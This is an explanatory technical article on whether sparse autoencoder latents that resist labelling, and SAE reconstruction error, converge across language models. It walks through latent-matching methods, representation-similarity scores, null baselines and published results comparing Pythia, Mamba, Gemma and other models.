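# Do uninterpretable features and sparse autoencoder reconstruction error converge across models?

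## Which parts of a model resist labelling, and what would it mean for them to converge?

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer into an output. In a language model, each layer produces one list for every token (a word or piece of a word). This list is called the token's activation vector, and it has a few thousand entries in models of ordinary size. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these vectors represent, usually in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this is Arabic text", that the network represents internally.

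Researchers in the field have long hoped that features recur across networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. They had found detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four image models, but called this evidence anecdotal. The claim is now called universality, or convergence. If it holds, a catalogue of features made for one model would be useful for others.

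Universality can be strong or weak. Under strong universality, similarly trained models all end up with the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine the elements of finite groups, for instance to work out the result of two successive reorderings of five objects. Mathematicians have several basic ways of writing such elements as matrices, and a network can build its solution from different selections of them. Every network in the study, across seven groups and two architectures, used the same algorithm of turning the elements into matrices, multiplying them and reading off the answer. The selection of matrices varied, even between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Chughtai and colleagues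 took this as support for weak universality, and it counts against strong universality.

That verdict was possible because the mathematics gave a complete list of candidate features in advance. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so researchers mostly compare the features they can recognise. Those features may converge because they correspond to conspicuous things in the training text, while the rest are specific to each model. It is also possible that the rest converge just as well and people only lack the words to describe them.

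### Splitting an activation into latents and a remainder

Single neurons, the individual numbers in a layer, make poor features because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and their leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. The networks represented only the two most important features when all five were constantly active. When features were rarely active, the networks represented more than two, but with interference, meaning that one active feature looked like weak activation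 of several others.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a small separate network, trained on the activations of a model that stays fixed. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero, which gives one number for each entry of a large dictionary. The entries are called latents, and on any one token nearly all of them are at zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by that latent's own direction and adds up the results. Training minimises a loss, which *SAGE* (2025) gives in its common form:

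‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Here x is the activation, x̂ the reconstruction and f the list of latent values, so the loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a charge on the total amount of latent activity. Some designs drop the charge and simply keep the k largest values. Whatever the design, an identity holds:

activation = bias + sum of (latent value × latent direction) + SAE error

The SAE error is by definition whatever the reconstruction leaves out. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies this error in its own right.

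In an invented example, model A has activation vectors of three numbers, and its SAE has five latents and no bias. At the word "Tuesday", the activation is (3.1, 1.5, 1.2), and three latents are active.

| Latent | Value | Direction | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (1, 0, 0) | days of the week |
| 2 | 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | "Tuesday", "February", the B of "Plan B", and weakly on some closing brackets |
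| 3 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | four tokens in ten |

The reconstruction is (3, 1.6, 0.8) and the error is (0.1, −0.1, 0.4). The loss on this token is 0.18 for the error plus 5λ for the latent activity.

Most evidence for universality comes from latents like latent 1. The rest of the vector is unlabelled, for different reasons. No description anyone has tried predicts when latent 2 fires. Latent 3 is dense. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens, and notes that they are difficult to interpret from their firing alone, though some track things like position in a sentence. The error vector has no latent to label. Engels and colleagues divide it into linear error, which a linear map of the activation predicts, and the nonlinear error left over.

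These categories can overlap, since a dense latent may also be hard to describe. The split between latents and error also depends on the dictionary. In the example, adding a sixth latent pointing along (0, 0, 1) would capture most of the error, and that latent might be easy or impossible to label.

### How a latent gets its label

Large dictionaries have millions of latents, so language models write most of the labels. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure for neurons. GPT-4 reads snippets of text and the neuron's activations on them, then writes a short description. A model then predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token of some text, using only the description. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

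In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted this to SAEs. They gave their labeller 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each latent. They also added tests that take less compute. In detection, the scoring model gets the label and a snippet and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in the snippet. In fuzzing, some tokens in the snippet are marked, and the scoring model predicts whether the marks are in the right places. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of the same labels, the highest of the tests they tried.

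In the example, the label "days of the week" would do well on all of these. For latent 2, a labeller might write "Tuesday and names of months", which wrongly predicts "March" and misses "Plan B".

A hard-to-describe latent is then one whose best label scores low, and which latents qualify depends on the labeller, the test and the cutoff. A high score does not prove that a label is informative either. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE latents. In 91.3% of the snippets where the latent fires, the strongest activation is exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where chance is 0.5, while language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and under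 a more cautious reconstruction the rule drops to 0.880, no longer clearly ahead of the language models. In the few cases where the rule was wrong, the language models rarely gave the same answer. The old scores are therefore probably not worthless, but they must be compared with rules that ignore the label before they can show that a label carries information.

### Why a label can fail

Perhaps latent 2 follows a rule that the labeller missed, since Tuesday, February and Plan B are each the second item of an ordered series. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found three latents that fire on base64, a scheme for writing data as letters and digits. One followed no obvious rule until they noticed that its strings decoded to ordinary text. Labellers also improve. In its summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, OpenAI reported that most of GPT-4's explanations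 scored poorly, with only a little over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons reaching 0.8, but that average scores rose with the capability of the explaining model. Sometimes a latent is easier to label by its effect on the output than by the text that activates it. Paulo and colleagues describe one with a detection score of only 0.6 that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. If labellers usually fail for reasons like these, latent 2 should turn up in other models about as often as latent 1 does, unless subtle features are also harder for models to learn.

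Alternatively, latent 2 may combine several features. Model A may have separate features for Tuesday, February and Plan B, but a dictionary of five entries has no room for them all. Bricken and colleagues make a similar conjecture, that a dictionary of limited size returns latents that each cover several finer features. Another model could then have all the same features while its SAE groups them differently, for example Tuesday with Thursday. A latent-by-latent comparison would find a weak match between the two models even though they represent the same features.

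A third possibility is that the underlying feature has more than one dimension. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that latents for the months lie in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B. If Model A arranges the items of a series in a circle, and so in a plane, latent 2 may be one arc of that circle. Its label would then sound arbitrary because the ends of the arc are arbitrary. Sun and colleagues found a simpler case among dense latents, many of which come in pairs that point in opposite directions and together cover one line. In the circular case, one would expect other models to have the same plane but not the same arc.

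Latent 2 could also be noise, a leftover of SAE training that tracks nothing the model uses. Even then, it could have a counterpart in another model. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model and fitted an SAE to the result. Many of its latents fired on a single token such as "file" or "nature", and others on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts like computer code. This kind of structure comes from the input text, so two models could share it without having learned anything in common. A match between unlabelled latents therefore means little without a null baseline, which measures how often such matches arise with no real correspondence.

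### Four senses of "the same"

Suppose researchers now train a Model B, with an SAE of its own, and look for latent 2 in it.

The most direct test is to run both models on the same text, record each latent's value on every token, and correlate the values between models. This requires no labels, which is a great advantage for latents that resist labelling. Bricken and colleagues did this for two one-layer language models that differed in their random seeds. The median latent correlated at 0.72 with its closest counterpart, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But Olah and colleagues had already warned that correlated features can differ in important ways. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies fire on many of the same pictures.

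Another option is to compare the latents' directions, but their coordinates can't be compared directly between models. Elhage and colleagues explain why using word embeddings. Applying any invertible transformation to the embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that follow, changes the numbers but not the model's behaviour. Model B could be Model A with the first and third coordinates swapped, in which case latent 2 would point along (0.8, 0.6, 0). Directions can therefore be compared only after mapping one model's space onto the other's. The same map must be used for all latents, because with a separate rotation for each, any direction could be made to match any other. Lan and colleagues pair latents by when they fire, then test whether the whole arrangement of directions is similar in the two models, using measures that ignore rotation.

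A looser sense of convergence is agreement in subspace, meaning the set of all directions one can mix from a given group. Latents 2 and 3 span the plane of vectors whose first entry is zero. Another SAE might cover the same plane with (0, 0.8, −0.6) and (0, 0, 1), neither of which is in the first dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that latents which change from one SAE training run to the next reflect low-dimensional structure that recurs. The group has to be small for a match to mean much, because any three independent directions in Model A span the whole space and would match trivially.

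Finally, latents can be compared by function, meaning their effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues found a pair of latents, one in each of their models, that both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their firing correlated at 0.98, but their effects across the whole vocabulary correlated negatively. Nearly all of that disagreement concerned tokens that were implausible in context, and both latents raised the probability of the full stop that actually follows. When Bricken and colleagues weighted effects by the tokens that actually came next, similarity in function mostly matched similarity in firing across their latents. They draw this conclusion only for one-layer models, where a latent acts on the output directly. In deeper models, there are later layers between the latent and the output.

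The subspace and function senses of convergence apply to SAE error with little change. The error has no units to pair up across models, so its "firing pattern" can only mean which tokens it is large on.

### Three distances of comparison

Whether convergence holds, in any of these senses, can depend on how much the things being compared differ. The smallest difference comes from retraining the SAE on the same model with a new random seed. Since the model has not changed, a latent's failure to reappear is evidence about the SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared latent directions across seeds and found matches for 91.8% of latents in a dictionary of 512, but for only 54.5% in a dictionary of 32,768. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counted only unique matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and fewer than 4% of latents passed. The two results do not contradict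 each other, because the models, SAEs and matching rules all differ, but they show that a percentage of latents that "converge" means little unless those details are reported with it.

The model-seed comparison retrains the model from a new random seed, with the same architecture and data. Bricken and colleagues' figure of 0.72 comes from this kind of comparison, which they describe as the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. Each new model also needs a new SAE, so the comparison includes all the variation from changing the SAE seed plus any variation between the models. The absence of latent 2 from Model B is evidence against convergence only to the extent that similar latents reliably survive a change of SAE seed on Model A.

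Comparing different models, which may vary in size, architecture or training data, matters most for a shared catalogue of features. Lan and colleagues, for example, compared Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. The models' activation vectors have 2,304 and 3,584 entries respectively, so a map between them has to change the number of dimensions as well as rotate. Lan and colleagues compared only models that split text into the same tokens, because they pair latents by correlating their activations on those tokens.

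## How can two models be compared on features no one can name?

Researchers can compare features' firing patterns and directions without labels. Scores computed on whole activation vectors also cover the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It is harder to determine what a given score means.

### Matching latents by when they fire

The usual starting point is the Pearson correlation. It is 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. To look for a latent's counterpart, one correlates its values with those of every latent in the other model and keeps the highest result. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, call this the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation (MPPC). For latent i of Model A, it is

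MPPC(i) = max over j of: mean[(aᵢ − āᵢ)(bⱼ − b̄ⱼ)] / (σ(aᵢ) × σ(bⱼ))

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the values of the two latents on each token, the bars mark averages, and σ is the standard deviation. Wang and colleagues used it on a million tokens to compare Pythia-160M, a small transformer (the architecture of most language models), with a Mamba model, which carries information along the text in a running state instead. Each of Mamba's 24 layers had an SAE with 24,576 latents, so every Pythia latent had nearly 590,000 candidates.

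For rare latents that fire with constant strength, the correlation is roughly the number of shared firings divided by the square root of the product of the two latents' total firings. Latent 2 from the earlier example fires on "Tuesday", "February" and the B of "Plan B". If Model B has a latent that fires on "Tuesday" and "Thursday", and all these tokens are equally common, the correlation is about 1/√(3 × 2), or 0.41. The score is middling only because the two SAEs group the same features differently. Some researchers ignore firing strength and use the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. In this example, it is 1/4, or 0.25.

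MPPC runs in one direction only. Latent 7 of Model A may have latent 12 of Model B as its best match while latent 12 correlates better with something else, and several latents of A can end up with the same partner. Lan and colleagues dropped such shared partners from their main results. Another option is to force a one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the assignment with the highest total similarity. Suppose two latents from each model have these similarities:

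| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Picking each row's maximum matches both A1 and A2 to B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.8 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. This one-to-one matching prevents a single latent in B from being the counterpart of many latents in A, but it can also leave a latent unmatched just because its close counterpart was paired with another latent. When one dictionary is larger than the other, some of its latents will be unmatched regardless of what the models have learned.

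### Matching directions, and the rotation problem

The standard measure for comparing directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It needs no preparation when two SAEs are trained on the same model, but without preparation it is close to meaningless between separately trained models. In the earlier example of swapped coordinates, latent 2's directions in the two models have a cosine similarity of only 0.36.

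*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect this problem. When a network's starting weights have no preferred direction, rotating its activations leaves the distribution of training paths unchanged, so there is no reason to expect two runs from different seeds to settle on the same orientation.

To compare features no one can name, one first fits a map from one model's activations to the other's. One records both models' activations on the same tokens, as matrices X and Y with a row per token, and finds the rotation R (strictly, a rotation or reflection) that minimizes ‖X − YR‖². This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YᵀX. If the models differ in width, a general linear map fitted by least squares can replace the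 rotation. Such a map can also stretch or discard directions, so it has more ways to produce a good fit. Even a rotation in 512 dimensions has about 131,000 free parameters, so either map should be tested on text that wasn't used to fit it.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, May 2026) shows how much the rotation can matter. It studies nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds, and a toy model for matching brackets. Between SAEs on different Pythia copies, the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation, so by that measure the models had nearly the same dictionary. McCann then ran one copy's SAE on another copy's activations. In most layers the explained variance was negative, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. After a Procrustes rotation, the explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations looked random. Their average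 distance from "no rotation" was 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

This is one independent researcher's work on small models, and parts of it are hard to reconcile. If the two spaces differ by a random rotation, the raw cosines should be low. Among 16,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest one to a given vector has a cosine of only about 0.2. Something other than shared features must therefore explain the figure of 0.9, and McCann calls the combination a puzzle in the post on the experiment, *Features of SAEs are universal*. High cosines could arise, for instance, if both SAEs began training from the same random directions and many latents never moved far from them. McCann also writes that earlier claims of universality rest on raw cosine, but some of the work listed in the post used other measures. Bricken and colleagues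 correlated activations, and Lan and colleagues used measures unaffected by rotation.

The repaired reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Gaussian noise with the right mean and covariance scores between 0.94 and 0.98 in the post's calibration. This noise contains no features, so a high score after rotation may show only that the rotation aligned the overall spread of the activations. Testing whether individual latents correspond would require checking whether they fire on the same tokens after the rotation.

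### Scores for the whole representation

Researchers can also compare two models' activation vectors directly, without an SAE. This comparison includes dense latents, hard-to-describe latents and SAE error, so its scores seem well suited to this question.

The simplest one is the share of variance in one model's activations that a linear map from the other model predicts:

R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

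with X and Y centred and B the best-fitting map. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) uses a least-squares fit in this way, as a similarity index beside the better-known ones.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first keeps only the highest-variance directions of each model, enough to account for a set share of the total variance. It then finds a mixture of the kept directions in each model such that the two mixtures correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations. SVCCA is usually applied to activations, but Lan and colleagues apply it to the directions of paired latents.

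Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no fitted map. For each model separately, one takes the dot product between the activation vectors of every two inputs, which gives a table of how similar the model makes any two inputs, and then compares the two tables. Rotating a model's activations leaves every dot product as it was, so orientation drops out. In its linear form, the score is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

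Stitching is a functional test in which one runs the early layers of Model A, passes their output through a trained linear map into the later layers of Model B, and measures how much worse the hybrid performs than the original. Bansal and others found in 2021 that such hybrids of image models lose little performance.

The trouble with R² and CKA is that high-variance directions dominate both. Suppose the directions that hold 90% of the variance in Model B are predictable from Model A with an R² of 0.95, and the directions that hold the other 10% are not predictable at all. The total is

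0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.855

An R² of 0.855, which would usually pass for strong convergence, could mean that every direction is predictable at 0.855, or that 90% of the variance is predictable at 0.95 and the last 10% not at all. If the unlabelled remainder sits mostly in that last 10%, we can learn almost nothing from the score about whether it converges.

With CKA the imbalance is worse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, write the linear version as a sum over pairs of principal directions, one from each model:

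CKA = Σᵢⱼ λ̂ᵢ λ̂′ⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)²

Each u is the pattern of values that the inputs take along one direction, and each λ̂ is that direction's variance, scaled so that the squares add up to 1. CKA therefore weights agreement by variance twice, once for each model. If both models have just two directions, holding 90% and 10% of the variance, and the squared agreement is 0.95 on the first and 0 on the second, CKA is 0.81 × 0.95 / 0.82, or about 0.94. Perfect agreement on the second direction would raise it only to about 0.95. SVCCA can discard the second direction entirely before the comparison.

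Canonical correlation without that first step weights every direction equally, which seems closer to what is needed. Kornblith and colleagues object that equal weighting discards real information, because large principal components are similar across training runs and useful across tasks. They also prove that once a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, any similarity index that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same score regardless of the representation's contents. Equal weighting is therefore usable only with far more tokens than dimensions, and even then it counts directions of pure noise as much as any other.

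Stitching weights directions by how much Model B's later layers depend on them, regardless of their variance. That would make it a good test of whether those layers use the remainder, but the hybrid can succeed even when the two models' representations differ, because the map can learn to produce any input that works for the later layers. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work by Smith and others in which functional agreement persisted although the representations did not match.

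The most direct solution is to score the remainder separately, as a share of its own variance. In the example, this means reporting 0.95 for the large directions and 0 for the small ones, without combining them. SAE error can be scored the same way, with the error vector as the prediction target.

### How high a score can chance produce?

Any similarity score needs a null baseline, especially when it comes from a search for the best match. The maximum over many candidates is higher than a typical candidate's score even if none is a true counterpart. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyses this problem for studies that compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Under mild assumptions, the amount by which chance can inflate that score grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the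 number of comparisons. Deeper models therefore look more alike by chance, because they have more layer pairs to compare. Wider models do too, because CKA between unrelated representations is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs.

With a million independent tokens, chance matches would be a small problem for latents that fire often, because the best of 24,576 unrelated candidates would correlate with such a latent at less than 0.01. But rare latents could still match well by chance. If a latent and each of the 24,576 candidates fired on 3 random tokens in the million, a single shared token would give a correlation of 0.33, and about one latent in five would have a match at least that good.

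*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why similarity scores need a null distribution. It compares a Mamba model with a Pythia model using Jaccard similarity, and the best scores for 12,288 Mamba latents all fall between 0.234 and 0.411. The paper sets a cutoff of 0.35 based on that range and reports that 99.98% of the latents are aligned. But even the best pair has fewer than half of its tokens in common, and two unrelated latents that each fire on 52% of tokens would also reach 0.35. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that their categories only describe the observed range and that a null distribution is still to be established. Until it is, the 99.98% can't count as evidence of convergence.

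Gröger and colleagues' correction works for any score. One shuffles which input in Model A goes with which input in Model B, repeats the entire analysis including the search for the best match, and does this a few hundred times. Let τ be the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if that is negative. A raw score of 0.50 with τ at 0.30 becomes 0.29.

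Shuffling tokens, however, removes every link between the two models, including links that come from the text they both read rather than from what they learned, such as token frequency and position. Suppose half the variance in each of two dense latents comes from the same effect of position, and the other half from something unique to its own model. The latents will correlate at 0.5, while shuffled tokens would give about zero, so the match would look very strong. Dense latents are the most affected because they vary on a large share of tokens, so position and frequency can shape their whole activation pattern. Sparse latents are less affected because a matching pair has to agree on a few particular tokens.

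Restricting the shuffle gives a stricter null. Swapping only whole passages of equal length keeps every token at its position, so the two latents above would still correlate at 0.5 under the null and would no longer appear to match. Swapping only occurrences of the same token controls for frequency in the same way. Gröger and colleagues warn that when samples come in groups, the shuffle has to preserve the grouping, and neighbouring tokens in a document are clearly grouped. They also point to a method by Cui and others (2022) that uses regression to remove the effect of shared input statistics. Whether to remove the effect of position is a matter of judgement, because two models that both track position do share a feature, though not a surprising one.

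Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a different baseline. They correlated neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seeds, over 100 million tokens. For comparison, they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximates a random rotation and turns every neuron into a mixture of all the neurons in its layer. They then calculated how much better a neuron matches real neurons than it matches mixtures:

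excess correlation = average over models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

The mixtures come from the same model reading the same text, so position and token frequency affect them too, and subtracting the baseline removes much of the correlation from such sources. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5, a cutoff that Gurnee and colleagues admit has no principled basis. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same baseline and cutoff to track neurons through training.

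If applied to SAE latents, this baseline would be easy for rare latents to beat and hard for dense ones. A mixture of many latents is active on nearly every token, so a latent that fires once in ten thousand tokens will hardly correlate with it, and almost any real match will beat the baseline. A dense latent can correlate well with a mixture. Because subtracting the baseline isolates agreement on individual axes, a dense latent's excess correlation may be near zero even if the other model has the same subspace.

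For their null, Lan and colleagues kept the same latents but shuffled the pairs. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 with latents paired by activation correlation and 0.009 with random pairs. This is strong evidence that the pairing matters, but only for the latents left after Lan and colleagues filtered the pairs, partly by which tokens the latents fire on.

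### Do low-variance directions converge?

Weighting and chance both matter in a current dispute about whether whole representations converge. In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even between image models and text models. Gröger and colleagues recalculated the evidence with their null. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its linear CKA with image models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when they instead measured whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together, and found little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

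You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied in September, in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, that this contrast mixes up two things. They linked all inputs into one network with the shortest possible total distance and checked whether two models produce the same links. Models also converged on this global measure after calibration. Agreement weakened at both local and global scales when the lengths of the links had to match too. Since every direction contributes to a distance, mismatched lengths could come from disagreement in low-variance directions, but they could equally come from models that share all the same directions and scale them differently. The finding therefore does not settle what happens in the remainder.

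Koepke and colleagues come closer, because they reduced representations to their highest-variance directions and then added the others back. They used 5,000 images with captions of about 500 words, and measured how similarly two models rank the distances between inputs. The rank correlation between an image model and a language model was highest, at 0.75, with just three directions, which held 80% of the weight in CKA. Adding the remaining directions lowered the correlation to 0.55, but lowered CKA on the same data by only 0.01. The added directions carried real structure, since distances based on a model's top three directions had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with distances based on all of them, and this figure kept rising as more directions were added. So an image model and a language model each have consistent fine structure that the other lacks, and CKA alone would not have revealed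 it.

Between two language models, by contrast, adding the lower directions reduced agreement by only 0.003 from its peak. The figure of 0.7 suggests that those directions substantially reorder a language model's distances. If so, two language models that still agree after the directions are added must share much of what the directions represent. Nearest-neighbour comparisons also support this. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of candidates from about a thousand to 15 million, agreement between the image and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two sizes of the OpenLlama language model continued to agree on the single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time with up to a million candidates, and agreement at that scale requires fine distinctions.

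This is encouraging for convergence between language models outside the most prominent directions, but the top three directions held only about 30% of the variance, so the rest includes much that a good SAE would reconstruct and that people could label. The comparison also used one vector for each caption, whereas SAE latents and SAE error vary from token to token.

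## Do hard-to-describe latents have counterparts in other models?

The best evidence so far suggests that most hard-to-describe latents have no counterparts in other models. Wang and colleagues found that the Pythia latents with the worst matches in Mamba were usually ones that neither they nor GPT-4o could interpret. This fits the view that models share their describable features and differ in the rest. But a flaw in an SAE can also make a latent hard to match and hard to label, and the experiment does not fully distinguish such flaws from real differences between the models.

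### How well latents match overall

Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M are convenient to compare because they were trained on the same text, use the same tokenizer, and both have 768-dimensional activation vectors. Wang and colleagues searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia latent, and the average MPPC was 0.681.

They also ran the same search on two easier targets. The average best match was 0.725 in a second copy of Pythia, trained from a different random seed, and 0.806 in new SAEs trained on the original Pythia. For a null baseline, they replaced the Mamba SAEs with random ones that had the same number of latents and the same sparsity. They repeated this 16 times and estimated that the average best match would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time.

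The preprint of the paper had higher headline figures (0.74, 0.76 and 0.81) because it used a different sample of text, OpenWebText. The conference version moves those to an appendix, along with several other variations:

| Setting | Mamba | Second Pythia | New SAEs on the same Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Computer code | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
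| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| SAEs that keep the k largest values | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

The order is the same in every row. But in the main experiment, the average match between Pythia and Mamba falls 0.319 short of perfect, and changing only the SAEs accounts for 0.194 of that shortfall. Changing the model's seed adds 0.081, and changing the architecture adds 0.044. Individual latents may not follow this breakdown, but about three fifths of the average mismatch would probably remain even if the two models were identical.

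Wang and colleagues also subtracted each latent's score in the second Pythia from its score in Mamba to isolate the effect of architecture. The difference was smaller than 0.05 for more than 60% of latents, and they interpret these latents as present in both architectures. That is reasonable for a latent that scores 0.9 in both comparisons, but one that scores 0.1 in both also has a difference of zero, with no sign of a counterpart in either model. Some of the 60% could therefore be latents that neither model shares.

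The share of latents with such low scores is unclear. More than 55% of Pythia's latents score above 0.7 in Mamba, and more than 25% score above 0.95. Because the average score is 0.681, at most 40% can be below 0.2, but the true share could be much smaller.

The claim that most latents have a counterpart is weaker for some pairs of architectures than for others, and the results also depend on the direction of the search. Wang and colleagues added RWKV, a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network. Pythia's latents had an average best match of 0.61 in RWKV, but RWKV's latents averaged only 0.49 in Pythia. Mamba's latents averaged 0.74 in Pythia, higher than Pythia's latents did in Mamba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having more layers of simple latents, which are easier to match.

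### Easier to describe, easier to match

Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand and found that nearly all those with correlations close to 1 were very simple, firing on a single token such as a prefix, a digit or a punctuation mark. More complex latents mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. For example, latents for the phrase "more or less" in the two models correlated strongly, while a latent for intellectual works such as treatises and hymns had a much weaker match in Mamba. Wang and colleagues could rarely find any pattern in pairs that scored below about 0.2.

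GPT-4o then rated latents on two scales, based on each latent's ten most strongly activating snippets, each 17 tokens long and shown with the activation on every token. The complexity scale ran from 1, for a single token such as an opening bracket, to 5, for varied contexts with a unifying theme such as feelings of togetherness. Few latents received a 5. Simpler latents tended to have better matches, both in the second Pythia and in Mamba. Match scores also fell from the early layers to the late ones, where latents tend to be more complex.

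The other scale, for monosemanticity, measured whether the snippets showed a consistent pattern at all. This is closer to whether a latent is hard to describe, and it was more strongly related to MPPC. Most latents rated polysemantic had an MPPC below 0.2, and most rated monosemantic had an MPPC above it.

That boundary is close to the highest average that random SAEs would plausibly produce. So the latents below it have matches about as good as random directions would give them. By this measure, they have no detectable counterpart in Mamba.

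Their best matches may still be better than chance, even if the correlation is too coarse to show it. Wang and colleagues report that, for Pythia's latents as a whole, the best match tends to sit at the same relative depth in Mamba, so a latent in layer 6 of 12 usually matches one near layer 12 of 24. Chance would not produce this alignment. If it also held for the latents below 0.2, some of their weak matches would be real. Checking this would not require training anything new.

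### Can a shared feature score below 0.2?

Wang and colleagues explain the middling scores of complex latents by firing strength. Two latents can respond to the same theme while one responds most strongly to some examples and the other to different ones. Suppose two rare latents fire on exactly the same four tokens, one with values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other with 4, 3, 2 and 1. Because they are at zero on nearly all other tokens, their correlation is about

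(1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1) / (1² + 2² + 3² + 4²) = 20/30 = 0.67

despite perfect agreement on when to fire. So a score of 0.67 could be a full match in meaning. Wang and colleagues consequently could not identify any latent as specific to one architecture, and they warn that other methods of finding differences between models can mistake this kind of mismatch for a missing feature.

The explanation does not cover the lowest scores, though. If two rare latents fire on the same tokens and neither one's values vary by more than a factor of r, their correlation cannot fall below about 2r/(1 + r²). For a fourfold range, the minimum is 0.47. A correlation of 0.2 would require the values to vary tenfold, with each latent weakest exactly where the other is strongest. Latents with scores under 0.2 must therefore usually fire on different tokens from their best matches.

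Even so, the models could share all of the underlying features. Suppose each SAE bundles five equally common features into one latent, and the two bundles have one feature in common. The latents then share one firing in five, and their correlation is 1/√(5 × 5), or 0.2. Each latent would look polysemantic in its top snippets and have a very poor match, although both models might represent all nine features. A latent that bundles 25 features would also have a correlation of 0.2 with its match, even if each feature had its own clean latent in the other SAE. Bundling alone can therefore produce the pattern that Wang and colleagues found.

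Noise in SAE training could also explain why hard-to-describe latents tend to lack matches. Wang and colleagues suggest that latents with very low scores may come from noise introduced in training the SAE or the model. A latent that tracks nothing would fire on an arbitrary set of tokens, so GPT-4o would find no theme in them and Mamba would have no match for it. In that case, the low score would be evidence about the SAE, not about whether the models' features converge.

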